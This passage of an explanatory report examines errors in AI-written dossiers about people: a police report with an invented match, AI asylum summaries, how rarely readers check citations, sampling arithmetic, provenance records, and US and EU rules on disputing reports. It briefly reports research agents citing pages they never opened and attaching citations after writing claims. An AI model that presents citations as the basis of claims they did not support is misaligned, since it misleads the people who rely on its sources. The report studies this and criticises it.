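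Accurate evidence might still have led to the same decision. The force also had high-confidence intelligence about local tension, including a call for people to "arm themselves", and the inspectors accept that the match was high-risk. AI did not produce every error either. Guildford admitted that the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers was a "professional assumption".

Somebody could have caught most of the errors with material that was public or already in the force's hands:

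| The police report of 24 October | What the evidence showed | Where the force could have looked |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match | Either club's list of past matches |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | 1,200, according to Dutch police | Its own records and the letter of 10 October, which gave about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was in a canal, apparently thrown in by opponents | Official Dutch reports it had already assessed |
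| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | The same reports |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | The same reports |

The first of these checks takes a minute or two. The second would have shown that two documents from one force gave 2,000 and 5,000 officers for the same operation, which should make a reader question the figures, though it wouldn't have revealed the right number. The Dutch police told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in connection with a different match in Paris, so the force may have attached a real number to the wrong event. The force could also have sent its draft to the Dutch police and asked whether they recognised the claims about Amsterdam.

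The force had a unit for this kind of work. But some of the material had not gone through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force might have caught the errors if it had used its existing procedure.

This dossier was about a group, which makes some checks harder. Anna Weber can point out that she was never fined, but no single supporter could answer for thousands of others. A claim about a group also depends on inferring what the rest are like from what some members did. The police told the committee that Maccabi fans "attack community members, not rival fans", and the MPs found evidence that a minority had been aggressive but none that the supporters as a whole had been. People close to a group can sometimes challenge such a claim, but the force didn't consult Birmingham's Jewish community until after the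 ban. The committee thought the force had therefore missed views that might have contradicted its own.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The British Home Office tested its AI summaries of asylum interviews before putting them into general use. In the 2024 pilot, caseworkers with a summary spent an average of 23 minutes less on each transcript than those without, a saving of 32%. Reviewers then assessed a sample of decisions from both groups and found them similar in quality. None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

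These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they found inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot couldn't test whether caseworkers would notice a bad one. The pilot was also small (334 cases with summaries and 95 without), and the caseworkers reported their own times. The Home Office reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered the survey, so that is probably six people.

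Answering an April 2026 parliamentary question about the error rates of these tools, the minister cited the 9% and the 23% from the pilot (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). The 9% comes from the specialists and the 23% measures how caseworkers felt, so neither is the share of errors that a caseworker would catch.

Norris wrote in a second answer, also titled *Asylum* and given on 28 April, that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. The summary tool had gone into operation the day before. The campaigners Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that caseworkers don't have to verify the AI's output against the original. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker could read the whole transcript and the summary without comparing them line by line.

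It is also unclear how the tool can save a third of the time if caseworkers read as carefully as before. Some of the saving may come from cases they had already read, since users described the summary as a refresher. If the rest comes from reading the transcript faster, that reading has become a weaker safeguard. Some caseworkers saved little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which suggests that they looked things up in it. References would make such checks quicker and probably more common.

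### How often readers open a citation

A link after every claim makes a dossier easy to check, but most people who read AI answers don't follow the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) used browsing records from a consenting panel and found that only 1% of visits to pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Most of those people were probably looking up something trivial, and an employer filling a job has more reason to be careful.

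People don't check references much, even when asked to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They didn't mention the references to the students, so that the students could decide whether to use them. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with worse references. Twelve students are too few to give precise rates, and none of them faced consequences for relying on a wrong answer.

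*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment on how citations affect trust. In it, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some people saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Part of the group was given random links as citations, which the software had collected for other people's questions.

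People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the links were random, though they trusted random links less than relevant ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, and more than half of participants never checked one. Holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address counted as checking, although an address alone can't confirm a claim.

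People who checked more trusted the answers less. Ding and colleagues expected this, on the theory that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The experiment can't show whether checking lowered trust or doubt led people to check. If doubt leads people to check, readers will check least when a dossier is persuasive, and they are more likely to miss a false claim about Weber if it fits well with the rest.

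Even the relevant links in this experiment played no part in producing the chatbot's answers. The software sent each finished answer to a search engine and attached the top results. Readers still gave those links extra trust, which supports the assumption that people take a citation to indicate where a claim came from.

Usage data from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, suggest the same thing. According to *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), the click rate on links was 5.5% for reports that a language model rated as high quality and 3.8% for those it rated as low quality. The reports that most need checking had the lower click rate, though researchers may click because a paper looks interesting rather than to check a claim.

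Even people who work with references for a living don't seem to check them reliably. *GhostCite* (2026) surveyed 30 peer reviewers of scientific papers and found that 23 didn't check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among researchers who used AI, 17% cited papers suggested by the AI without reading them. Many of the AI users knew the danger, since 41% came across invented citations often or very often.

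The employer may also be the first to open a cited page, since the AI system may not have opened it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that two systems built on Claude models opened at most 3.5% of the links they cited and otherwise relied on what the search results showed.

### Checking everything, a sample or the claims that matter

Suppose Weber's dossier has 300 claims and six of them are false. A checker who made no mistakes would find all six by checking every claim, but at five minutes a claim this would take 25 hours. The professional investigators in the profiling study charged an average of $72 an hour, so the check would cost $1,800 for a dossier that cost about $100 to produce. Few employers will pay that for each applicant. Those who insist on checking every claim will probably spend less time on each, as the two reviewers in Chicago did at about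 19 seconds a finding.

A spot check is cheaper. The employer picks 30 of the 300 claims at random and checks those. The chance that the sample contains none of the six errors is

(270/300) × (269/299) × (268/298) × (267/297) × (266/296) × (265/295) ≈ 53%.

Each fraction is the chance that one more error falls among the 270 claims the employer didn't pick. The spot check therefore finds at least one error only 47% of the time, even if the checker recognises every error in the sample. If the checker misses a quarter of them, the chance falls to about 38%.

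An employer who finds one error can still miss the others. The sample contains 0.6 of the six errors on average, so about 5.4 remain in the dossier. If the false claim about the fine is the one that would lose Weber the job, the employer has a 10% chance of checking it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the employer would have to check 117 claims, which would take nearly ten hours.

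A clean sample doesn't prove much either. If 27 of a dossier's 300 claims were false, a random check of 30 claims would find none of the false ones about once in 20 times.

Sampling is much better for measuring how reliable a process is than for checking the claims about one person. In a sample of 203 asylum summaries, 22% failed a first check. If the sample was random, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough for a manager deciding whether the tool is fit for use but doesn't help an applicant whose summary wasn't in the sample.

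The third option is to check only the claims that could change the decision. An earlier example had 290 routine claims that were 99% accurate and ten damaging ones that were 70% accurate, with about six errors expected in total. Checking the ten damaging claims takes 50 minutes and should find three errors, the ones that would do the most harm. Checking 30 random claims takes two and a half hours and should find 0.6 errors.

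More generally, a check is worth making when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the claim is false and the check reveals it, L is the loss from acting on the false claim, and c is the cost of the check. Five minutes at $72 an hour costs $6. For an accusation with a 30% chance of being false, the check pays for itself if a mistake would cost more than $20. For a job title with a 1% chance of being false, the mistake would have to cost more than $600. If the employer would make the same decision either way, L is zero and there is no reason to check.

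The choice of whose loss to count as L makes a large difference. An employer who wrongly rejects Weber may lose very little, because it can hire the next candidate, but Weber loses the job. An employer who counts only its own loss will therefore check too few accusations.

The method also depends on choosing the right claims to check, and a reader who has already formed a view will choose badly. Someone who wants to hire Weber will check the fine but accept "No litigation was found" unchecked, although that claim could change the decision just as easily. It would help to decide before opening the dossier which kinds of claim to always check, such as accusations, the system's own conclusions and statements that a search found nothing.

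The West Midlands report shows what this method would miss. A careful reader would have checked the claims about violence in Amsterdam and learned from the Dutch reports that several were wrong. The same reader might have skipped the West Ham match, because a fixture two years earlier had no bearing on the decision. Yet a match that never happened is a better warning than an exaggerated number, because it suggests that nobody had checked the document. An employer could therefore check every claim that might decide the case, plus a few others chosen at random. An invented employer in that small sample is a reason to send the whole dossier back, though a misspelled street can wait.

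### Whether a human reviewer is safeguard enough

Officials often answer concerns about AI errors by pointing to the person who makes the decision. Norris's second answer, for example, describes the summary tool as an aid that can't decide a claim. The implied argument is that a person will catch the errors before they do harm, because the AI only drafts and the person reads the evidence and decides.

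The conclusion also follows only if the person compares the draft with the evidence closely enough to notice errors. In Birmingham, a staff member, the officer who prepared the report, the senior leaders who approved it and the advisory group all missed the false claims. The elected commissioner who oversees the force came close to catching them. At the hearing on 1 December, he quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted the intelligence, but also said he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in it.

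Several reviewers should be much safer than one if they check independently. If each of four people has an even chance of catching an error, it gets past all four only about 6% of the time. In Birmingham, though, each reader could assume that an earlier one had done the checking. The committee accepts that the advisory group wouldn't have wanted to second-guess the police. If nobody checks because everybody relies on the staff member, having four reviewers is no safer than having one.

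Alsherif and Deen instead object that the tool shapes what caseworkers see, because it writes the summary they read before deciding. If the summary leaves out a fact, having a caseworker sign off at the end doesn't restore it. The reply is that caseworkers must also read the transcript, and that the pilot found no drop in the quality of decisions. However, the pilot did not include the bad summaries, which weakens this reply.

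A reviewer may also hand the judgement to the AI. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported in October that the IOPC was investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire for alleged gross misconduct. The detective is alleged to have used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations, and to have entered sensitive personal information into it. The force had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting and summarising, on condition that officers kept operational, sensitive and personal data out of it. The investigation, which has made no finding, covers the 13 months up to June 2026, when the force referred the case after an internal review.

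If the allegations are true, a human was in charge throughout and asked the tool for the reasons a reviewer would later read. Such reasons may be fluent and complete even if they played no part in the decision. The case also shows the limits of written rules, since the force's conditions evidently didn't determine how officers would use the tool.

Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) describes a separate criminal investigation in the same force into whether an officer used AI to create evidence in several cases. In October, Thorne's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

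There is also good evidence that people catch errors. They catch absurd ones easily. TechSpot describes an AI-written police report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because a Disney film had been playing in the background. A human noticed the error before anyone submitted the report. People also catch plausible errors when checking is their task. The Home Office's specialists, the Chicago reviewers and the New York Times reporters all did so, with instructions to check and the source material in front of them.

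The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as review. Someone whose job is to find errors, with the sources open and enough time, is a real but imperfect safeguard, while a decision-maker who receives a finished dossier with a link after every sentence will probably open few of the links. Removing the human would be worse, because nobody could then call the regulator about Weber's fine. But the employer should have someone other than the manager who requested the dossier make that call, and should hold the decision until the regulator answers.

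## What records make a dossier auditable

If the regulator answers that it fined a different Anna Weber, the employer can cross out the claim, but the vendor still has to find out how the mistake happened and which other clients received it. For that, the vendor needs a provenance record, stored data showing which source, version, step and person or system produced a claim, because a link to the notice is not enough. A dossier is auditable if an outsider, such as a court's expert, can use these records to retrace each claim without relying on the vendor's word.

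### What a record must hold

The record should include the exact passage, because a reader given only a reference to a 50-page judgment has to search for it. The record should also include a saved copy of the page and the time the agent captured it, since live pages change or disappear.

A hash, or file fingerprint, is a code that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it shows whether anyone has altered the saved copy. SHA-256, a common method, turns any file into 64 characters. The code for a file containing only the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. An outsider can recalculate the saved page's hash and compare it with the one in the record. With about 10^77 possible codes, two different files will practically never share one by accident.

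The record also has to cover what the agent did. It should include the search query, because "Anna Weber Norvik" and "Anna Weber fraud" bring up different pages, and the model's version, because Chen and colleagues found that accuracy can change with the model. Identity evidence should list each detail that matched, conflicted or was missing, and where it came from. If the claim is an inference, the record needs the premises and the reasoning.

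People add the remaining entries. A reviewer records what they opened and what they decided. If somebody later corrects the claim, the record keeps the old wording and a list of who received it.

Here is an invented record for the claim that Weber was finance director of Norvik Ltd from 2016 to 2019:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as first written | "She was finance director of Norvik Ltd from 2016 to 2019." |
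| Cited source | Company register, list of Norvik's officers |
| Exact passage | "Weber, Anna M. Finance director. Appointed 1 March 2017. Resigned 30 June 2019." |
| Other source | Weber's CV, page 1: "Finance Director, Norvik Ltd, 2016–2019" |
| Time of capture | Register: 2 November 2026, 10:42 UTC. CV: received from the employer on 30 October |
| Saved copies and hashes | norvik-officers.pdf (7d1e40b9…), weber-cv.pdf (c25a9f03…) |
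| Search query | "Norvik Ltd officers", in the company register. One company found |
| Model | Name, dated version, settings and the full instructions it received |
| Identity evidence | The register's full birth date and middle initial match her application form. No detail conflicts |
| Origin | The agent wrote the sentence first and added the register citation afterwards. When the vendor changed the CV's start date to 2014 and repeated the step, the agent wrote 2014 |
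| Reasoning | None needed, since each source states its own dates |
| Reviewer | J. Okafor, 3 November. Opened both sources. The register supports the post and 2019, but gives 2017 as the start |
| Correction | 4 November: "Weber's CV gives 2016 as the year she became finance director of Norvik, and the company register gives 2017." Sent to the employer, which had received the first version on 2 November |

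With this record, an outsider can open the saved register page, confirm its hash and see the discrepancy. A vendor would probably be most tempted to leave out the origin entry, which shows that the claim didn't come from the register.

### A common format and a guide for investigators

Records are easier to audit if every vendor writes them in the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format called *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, eds., 2013). It describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

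In Weber's case, the CV, the register page and the finished sentence are entities. Drafting is an activity that used the CV and produced the sentence. The vendor and its AI system are agents. The vendor can also use PROV to record that the corrected sentence derives from the first version.

A record can meet the PROV standard and still be false. *The PROV Data Model*, part of the manual for the prov software library, notes that two people can make conflicting assertions about the same thing and both are valid PROV. For example, a vendor could record that the sentence derives from the register when it came from the CV. Using PROV is also voluntary.

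Investigators of war crimes need more than a format, because the other side in a trial can challenge every photograph and post. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's law school wrote a manual for them, the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2022). According to the *Berkeley Protocol*, lawyers who want a court to admit online material must typically establish that it is authentic and show its chain of custody, meaning who has held it and what they did with it. The court can't treat the material as reliable if investigators collect or preserve it by unsound methods.

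A blog post also called *Berkeley Protocol* (2025) lists the manual's six phases as online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. Preservation comes before verification, which is a good order for dossiers too. If an agent finds an accusation against Weber on an obscure website, it should save the page before anyone decides whether to believe it. By the time someone proves the accusation false, the owner may have deleted the page, and Weber may need the copy to show where the accusation began.

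The Protocol is guidance on investigating violations of international law, so no background-check company has to follow it. It also predates research agents. An investigator who follows it can prove that a page existed and that nobody tampered with the copy, but an auditor would still need other evidence that a model used that page to write a particular sentence.

### What US intelligence analysts must cite

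The rules for American intelligence agencies come closer to what a dossier needs. Directive 203 covers how analysts reason and express uncertainty, and Directive 206 covers their sources. The latter, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (2015), requires a numbered endnote whenever analysts cite a source directly or a specific part of their analysis depends on one. The endnote identifies who produced the source, its date, the page number if there is one, and a label precise enough to retrieve it. Analysts should cite the most original usable source, so they would cite a regulator's notice rather than a news article about it.

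They also describe the source's quality, including its age, possible bias and any risk of deception. The text has to explain why a source matters if a reader who opened it wouldn't see why. A dossier, for example, would have to explain why a house sale appears under a claim about financial strain. The directive strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole, covering their weaknesses and which of them conflict.

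Web pages and phone calls used as sources can disappear, so the agency must keep a record of each for at least a year. If the report's judgments are meant to hold for a set period, the agency must keep the record for that period or five years, whichever is shorter.

ICS 206-01, a supplement from December 2024, covers public and commercial data and adds rules for AI. It replaced a 2017 version that the public couldn't read, according to Federal News Network, so companies can now borrow from it. Zubic's *ICS 206–01* lists what analysts have to document about an AI tool: its name, measured performance, training data origin, version and relevant settings. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard* reproduces an example from the supplement that quotes the whole prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. A reader of that example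 knows what the analyst asked for but can't tell which passage, if any, supports a given sentence in the answer.

The rule on resold data may be more useful for background checks. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains that when a data provider isn't the original source, the citation should identify who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and what anyone has added or changed. Under a rule like this, RentGrow would have had to name LexisNexis as the source of the middle names it allegedly used for matching, and an applicant listed with a stranger's middle name could have found the mistake. MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that the supplement also tells agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data, which would discourage them from passing on a raw list of "possible matches".

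But the directive doesn't cover searches that find nothing. It allows optional references for background reading, but forbids adding them solely to show the scope of the research. An analyst who searched six court databases and found nothing on Weber would therefore have no source to cite, and the endnotes might not mention the search. The rules also apply only to the intelligence agencies, which can get exemptions for particular types of report. Both documents were on ODNI's archived list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, with a note that all such policies were under review.

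### Police reports and Draft One

California's SB 524 is narrower but legally binding. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as *Penal Code section 13663* and requires police agencies to disclose when AI wrote all or part of an official report and to name the program. The officer must sign a statement that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage used to produce the draft.

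The law followed a dispute over Draft One, a tool from the body-camera company Axon. Draft One transcribes audio from an officer's camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a report for the officer to edit and sign. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published an investigation showing that the tool didn't save its drafts. Officers copied the text into their own records system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window.

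EFF objected that nobody could then tell which words came from the officer and which from the software. A suspect might say "yeah" just to show they are listening, and the model might write it up as agreement. If the final report contains a confession, a court would want to know whether the officer heard one or failed to correct the draft. An officer who lied could also blame the AI. And supervisors couldn't measure how often officers corrected mistakes, which they would need to know before relying on officers to catch them.

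Axon gave several reasons for not storing drafts. One of its managers said at a roundtable that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another employee argued that an officer using a word processor doesn't have to save every draft either. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) says that keeping unsaved text in the browser prevents reports from being stored outside the police force's own records system. The company also told KQED that officers had to fill in prompts in the draft and sign off on its accuracy (*New State Law Requires Additional Safeguards When Police Use Generative AI*).

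The comparison with a word processor is weak. If an officer types a sentence and deletes it, the person who will testify made both decisions. An AI draft comes from a transcript and a model, and the officer may sign a sentence they would never have written. EFF argues similarly that because there are two authors, there should be two records. The worry about extra copies of police reports is more reasonable, but a force could address it by storing the first draft in its own system.

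Police representatives had a better argument about the amount of material. The Police Officers Research Association of California, a lobbying group, told KQED that the original bill would have made forces keep every AI draft and interim version. The final law requires them to keep only the first draft, which a court can compare with the signed report. It also provides that a draft isn't the officer's statement, which should make it harder for a defence lawyer to present an honest correction as a change of story.

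When the governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that unless Axon changed the product, forces would have to save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon promised to comply, and its 2026 guide describes a setting that keeps the original drafts. The setting is off by default, which Axon says gives forces time to update their policies first, so a California force has to turn it on. The force also has to be careful with another setting, which deletes a draft when the recording behind it reaches the end of its storage period, even if the force still has the report.

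The saved draft doesn't always show where a sentence came from. Officers can type or dictate extra details before the model writes, and Axon logs that they provided some but doesn't store the details themselves. Suppose the first draft includes "the suspect made a threatening gesture" but nobody mentions a gesture on the recording. An auditor with the draft, the recording and the log can't tell whether the officer supplied that detail or the model made it up.

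Comparing the first draft with the final report can mislead too. To make sure officers read the draft, a police force can require them to change 10% to 40% of the words before submitting it, and moving words around counts as a change. So if an officer altered a fifth of the text, an auditor can't conclude that a fifth of it was wrong, or even that the officer checked it.

Finding the relevant reports used to be difficult as well. EFF asked several police agencies for lists of reports written with Axon's Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't produce one, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 reports by searching for a disclosure it required in each. Axon's guide now describes a usage report that covers a whole agency. An auditor sampling AI-written dossiers needs a similar list of them, because a record for each claim is little help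 if the auditor can't find the dossiers.

SB 524 would cover few of the dossiers that employers buy. It applies to California police forces, and its definition of AI refers to systems that draft reports from camera recordings or improve an officer's dictated report. It would not cover the Copilot search that produced the imaginary West Ham match. Nor does it require the reports it covers to list sources for each claim.

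### The EU AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act puts duties on private companies and governments that make or use systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess job applicants, borrowers or asylum seekers. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems work. Articles 19 and 26 require makers and the organisations using the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

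The original text applied these duties to such uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest.

An event log is different from a record of claims. A log might show that an agent started at 10:40, opened 60 pages and finished at 11:05. This could help an engineer find out why the system crashed, but the employer still couldn't trace the claim about the fine to a particular page. The Act sets more specific logging requirements for systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. A similar rule for names and birth dates would make it possible to answer many of the questions about which Anna Weber the regulator fined.

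| Standard | What it requires or offers | Whom it binds | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | A format for recording sources, steps and responsibility | Nobody | Whether any entry is true |
| Berkeley Protocol | Methods for collecting, preserving and verifying online evidence | Nobody | Whether a model used the evidence |
| Directive 206 and ICS 206-01 | Endnotes, descriptions of sources, details of AI tools | US intelligence agencies | Empty searches, and the passage behind each AI-written sentence |
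| SB 524 | First AI draft, user's name, footage, signature | California police forces | Support for each claim, and what the officer typed in |
| EU AI Act | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Makers and users of high-risk systems in the EU | Support for and origin of each claim |

### What good records can't show

A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since somebody calculated the hash. It doesn't prove that the page was true, or even that it was ever online. A News-USA Today page featuring invented experts can be hashed just as a court judgment can. A vendor that holds both the saved page and the hash could also edit the page, calculate a new hash and replace the old one. The vendor can rule that out by depositing the hash with an independent party on the day of capture. That party doesn't need to see the page.

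If the auditor downloads the register page again and its hash differs from the recorded one, the site may only have updated the date in a footer. The auditor should compare the passages before accusing anyone of tampering.

An auditor might instead rerun the same request to see whether the agent writes the same dossier. It often won't, because models choose words partly at random, search results change and vendors retire old models. If an agent makes 30 choices in a run and repeats each with 98% probability, it will repeat all of them only 55% of the time (0.98^30). A different result therefore doesn't show that the first dossier was wrong, and an identical one may contain the same mistakes.

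Retracing the original run from the saved pages is more useful. If an auditor needs to know what influenced a sentence, the vendor can repeat just the step that wrote it with an altered source, as in the record for Weber's job. This works only while the same model version is available, so the vendor should run these tests before retiring that version.

Detailed records are also a privacy risk. To show why it rejected 49 other people called Anna Weber, the vendor would have to store their birth dates and perhaps their addresses, though none of them applied for a job. The saved pages may include medical details or the names of children. If the audit file were stolen, it would expose more personal information than the dossier contains.

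Replacing a birth date with its hash gives little protection. A 60-year span has only about 21,900 dates, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in less than a second to look for the match. The vendor should encrypt the file, limit who can open it and log each time someone does. For a rejected namesake, recording "birth year differs" and deleting the year may be enough, though an auditor then has to trust that the comparison was right.

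Some sources have to stay secret. A former colleague may speak to an investigator about Weber only on condition of anonymity, and police may need to protect an informant. Under Directive 206, the agency stores the report with full sourcing and removes the sources from any version it publishes. A dossier vendor could do the same and let an independent inspector open the full version.

That protects the source, and an inspector can confirm that the colleague exists and said what the dossier reports, but the employer still can't judge whether the colleague had a grudge. The dossier can describe the source without a name, for example as "a former colleague who left after a dispute with Weber". If even that would identify the colleague, the employer can't weigh the accusation, and leaving it out seems fairer than letting it decide the case.

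### What a standard for dossiers would have to add

The largest gap is in whom the rules cover. The rules for intelligence agencies and California police don't apply to an American company that sells AI-written dossiers to landlords, and the company can ignore PROV and the Berkeley Protocol. It has legal duties about accuracy, but none of these five standards requires it to keep a record like the one for Weber's job. A new standard would have to bind the vendor that compiles the dossier, wherever its information comes from. It should also require the buyer to record who checked what before the decision.

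The standard would also have to require a separate record for each claim, so a sentence with three claims should have three entries. SB 524 treats the whole report as a single unit, and the AI Act's logs track the system's operation. An employer who wants to know about the fine has no use for 25 minutes of system events.

Identity evidence needs its own rule. A perfect citation to the regulator's notice would satisfy Directive 206 even if the notice were about another Anna Weber, because the required endnote describes the source and not its connection to the subject. The standard could require the vendor to list which identifiers it compared and which the source lacked. If TransUnion's alerts had included the entry "birth date: not compared", a car dealer would at least have had a reason to ask whether the alert was about the right person.

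Vendors should have to record whether the agent chose a citation before or after it wrote the sentence. They could test a sample of claims by altering their sources. If a search found nothing, the record should show what the search covered and how many results were unresolved.

The storage periods in the existing rules are too short. Weber may not learn of the mistake until another employer rejects her two years later. By then, an American agency could have deleted its copy of the web page, and a European company could have deleted its logs. It would make more sense for the vendor to keep the records until the time for disputing the last decision that relied on the dossier has passed. The vendor would then delete them, which limits how long the other Anna Webers' details stay on file.

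Software can keep most of these records cheaply, although vendors will object to the cost, as the police did over drafts. It can store the passage, page, time, hash, query and model version for all 300 claims. At two megabytes per saved page and two pages per claim, the dossier on Weber would take up 1.2 gigabytes, which costs a few cents a month to store. Only the identity judgements and the reviewer's findings need a person, and the standard could require those only for the ten or so claims that might lose her the job.

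## What the subject of a dossier can see and dispute

Records like these help an auditor after the event. Anna Weber could have caught the mistake about the fine much earlier, because she knows that no regulator has fined her and can supply her birth date and job history to show that the notice is about someone else. But the subject is usually the last to see a dossier, if she sees it at all. The employer orders it, reads it and decides, and the candidate gets a short rejection email. First Advantage made its corrections too late to save either of Richard Williams's jobs.

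Long before AI compiled reports on people, US senators worried that the subjects couldn't see or dispute them. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), filed against the hiring-software company Eightfold, describes the debates that led to the Act in 1970. Senator William Proxmire spoke of a company with dossiers on 45 million people, including notes on their drinking and adultery, collected largely by talking to neighbours. A Senate report warned that a person who doesn't know he lost a job because of a report "has no opportunity to be confronted with the charges against him".

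A subject's denial isn't proof, though. In the earlier example, if all 60 candidates whose dossiers mentioned a fine denied it, the employer couldn't tell from the denials alone which ten the regulator had fined. A detail that someone can check, such as a birth date to compare with the regulator's file, is much more useful.

### Following a disputed claim through US law

Suppose an American employer buys the dossier on Weber from a vendor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) applies if the vendor is a consumer reporting agency. The Act defines this as anyone who, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to third parties. A consumer report is any communication from such an agency that bears on a person's credit, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that someone uses or expects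 to use to decide on credit, insurance or a job, or for another purpose the Act allows. The definition doesn't depend on the technology, so having a language model write the report doesn't exempt a vendor.

Weber should learn about the dossier before the vendor compiles it, because the employer has to tell her in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and has to get her written permission. The vendor may supply the report only if the employer certifies that it has done both and will follow the Act's rules on rejecting candidates.

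While compiling the report, the vendor must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", so an error isn't automatically a breach. A vendor whose agent accepted the first Anna Weber it found would have a weak defence. Its defence would be much better if the agent had compared full birth dates but the regulator's notice had given a wrong one. For public records that could hurt a job applicant, the vendor must also either tell her at the time that it is reporting them and to whom, or keep strict procedures to make sure they are complete and up to date.

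If the employer plans to reject Weber even partly because of the dossier, it must first give her a copy and a summary of her rights. This step is the most likely to save her the job because she can point out the mistake while the employer is still deciding. Tenants have less protection because a landlord only has to notify an applicant after turning her down. The landlord must then name the agency and tell her she can ask it for a free copy within 60 days.

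Weber can also ask the vendor for her file. The vendor must disclose its contents, its sources, and anyone who obtained a report on her for employment in the past two years. But the Act defines a file as information the agency has recorded and retained, so a vendor that deletes its working material after every job will have little to show her. The vendor also doesn't have to disclose "risk scores or predictors", although separate rules cover credit scores.

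If Weber disputes the fine, the vendor must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. If she asks, it must also notify employers who received the deleted claim in the past two years.

A careless investigation can confirm the mistake. If the vendor asks the regulator whether it fined an Anna Weber in 2018, the regulator will say yes. The vendor has to ask which Anna Weber the regulator fined.

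Deleting a claim for good is harder for a research agent than for a traditional credit bureau. The Act requires agencies to have reasonable procedures to keep deleted information from reappearing. A bureau can remove a line from its database, but an agent that runs a new web search for every client will find the same notice again. The vendor would need to keep a list of rejected matches and have the agent check it each time.

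The deadlines don't suit the pace of hiring either. The Act doesn't set how many days the employer must wait between giving Weber the copy and rejecting her, and it doesn't require the employer to keep the job open during a dispute. If the employer waits a week and the vendor takes the full 30 days, Weber could win her dispute about three weeks after the employer offers the job to someone else.

Inferences are harder to dispute than facts. If the house sale, the late filing and the move all happened, the vendor can verify each one and keep the claim about financial strain. Weber can argue that the claim is incomplete without the divorce that explains the sale. If the investigation doesn't settle the matter, she can add a short statement to her file, and the vendor must include it or a summary in later reports that repeat the claim.

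### When the employer runs the search itself

An employer can avoid most of these duties by giving Weber's name to a research agent and reading the result. Because the employer is collecting information for its own use and not supplying a report to a third party, it probably isn't a consumer reporting agency. The FCRA therefore wouldn't require it to tell her about the search, show her the result or investigate her objections.

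The Act covers companies that assemble information for the purpose of supplying consumer reports. The AI company that runs the agent assembles information and charges for it, but supplying consumer reports may not be its purpose, because people also use a general-purpose assistant to plan holidays and write code. A company that advertised the same agent for vetting job candidates would be much easier to bring under the Act.

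New York City requires employers to give candidates ten business days' notice before using an AI tool in hiring (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). But such a notice wouldn't tell Weber that the tool had found somebody else's fine.

Weber's protection under the FCRA therefore depends on who ran the search. If a vendor and an employer sent the same request to the same model and got the same false accusation, she would have a right to see only the vendor's version.

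### The Eightfold lawsuit

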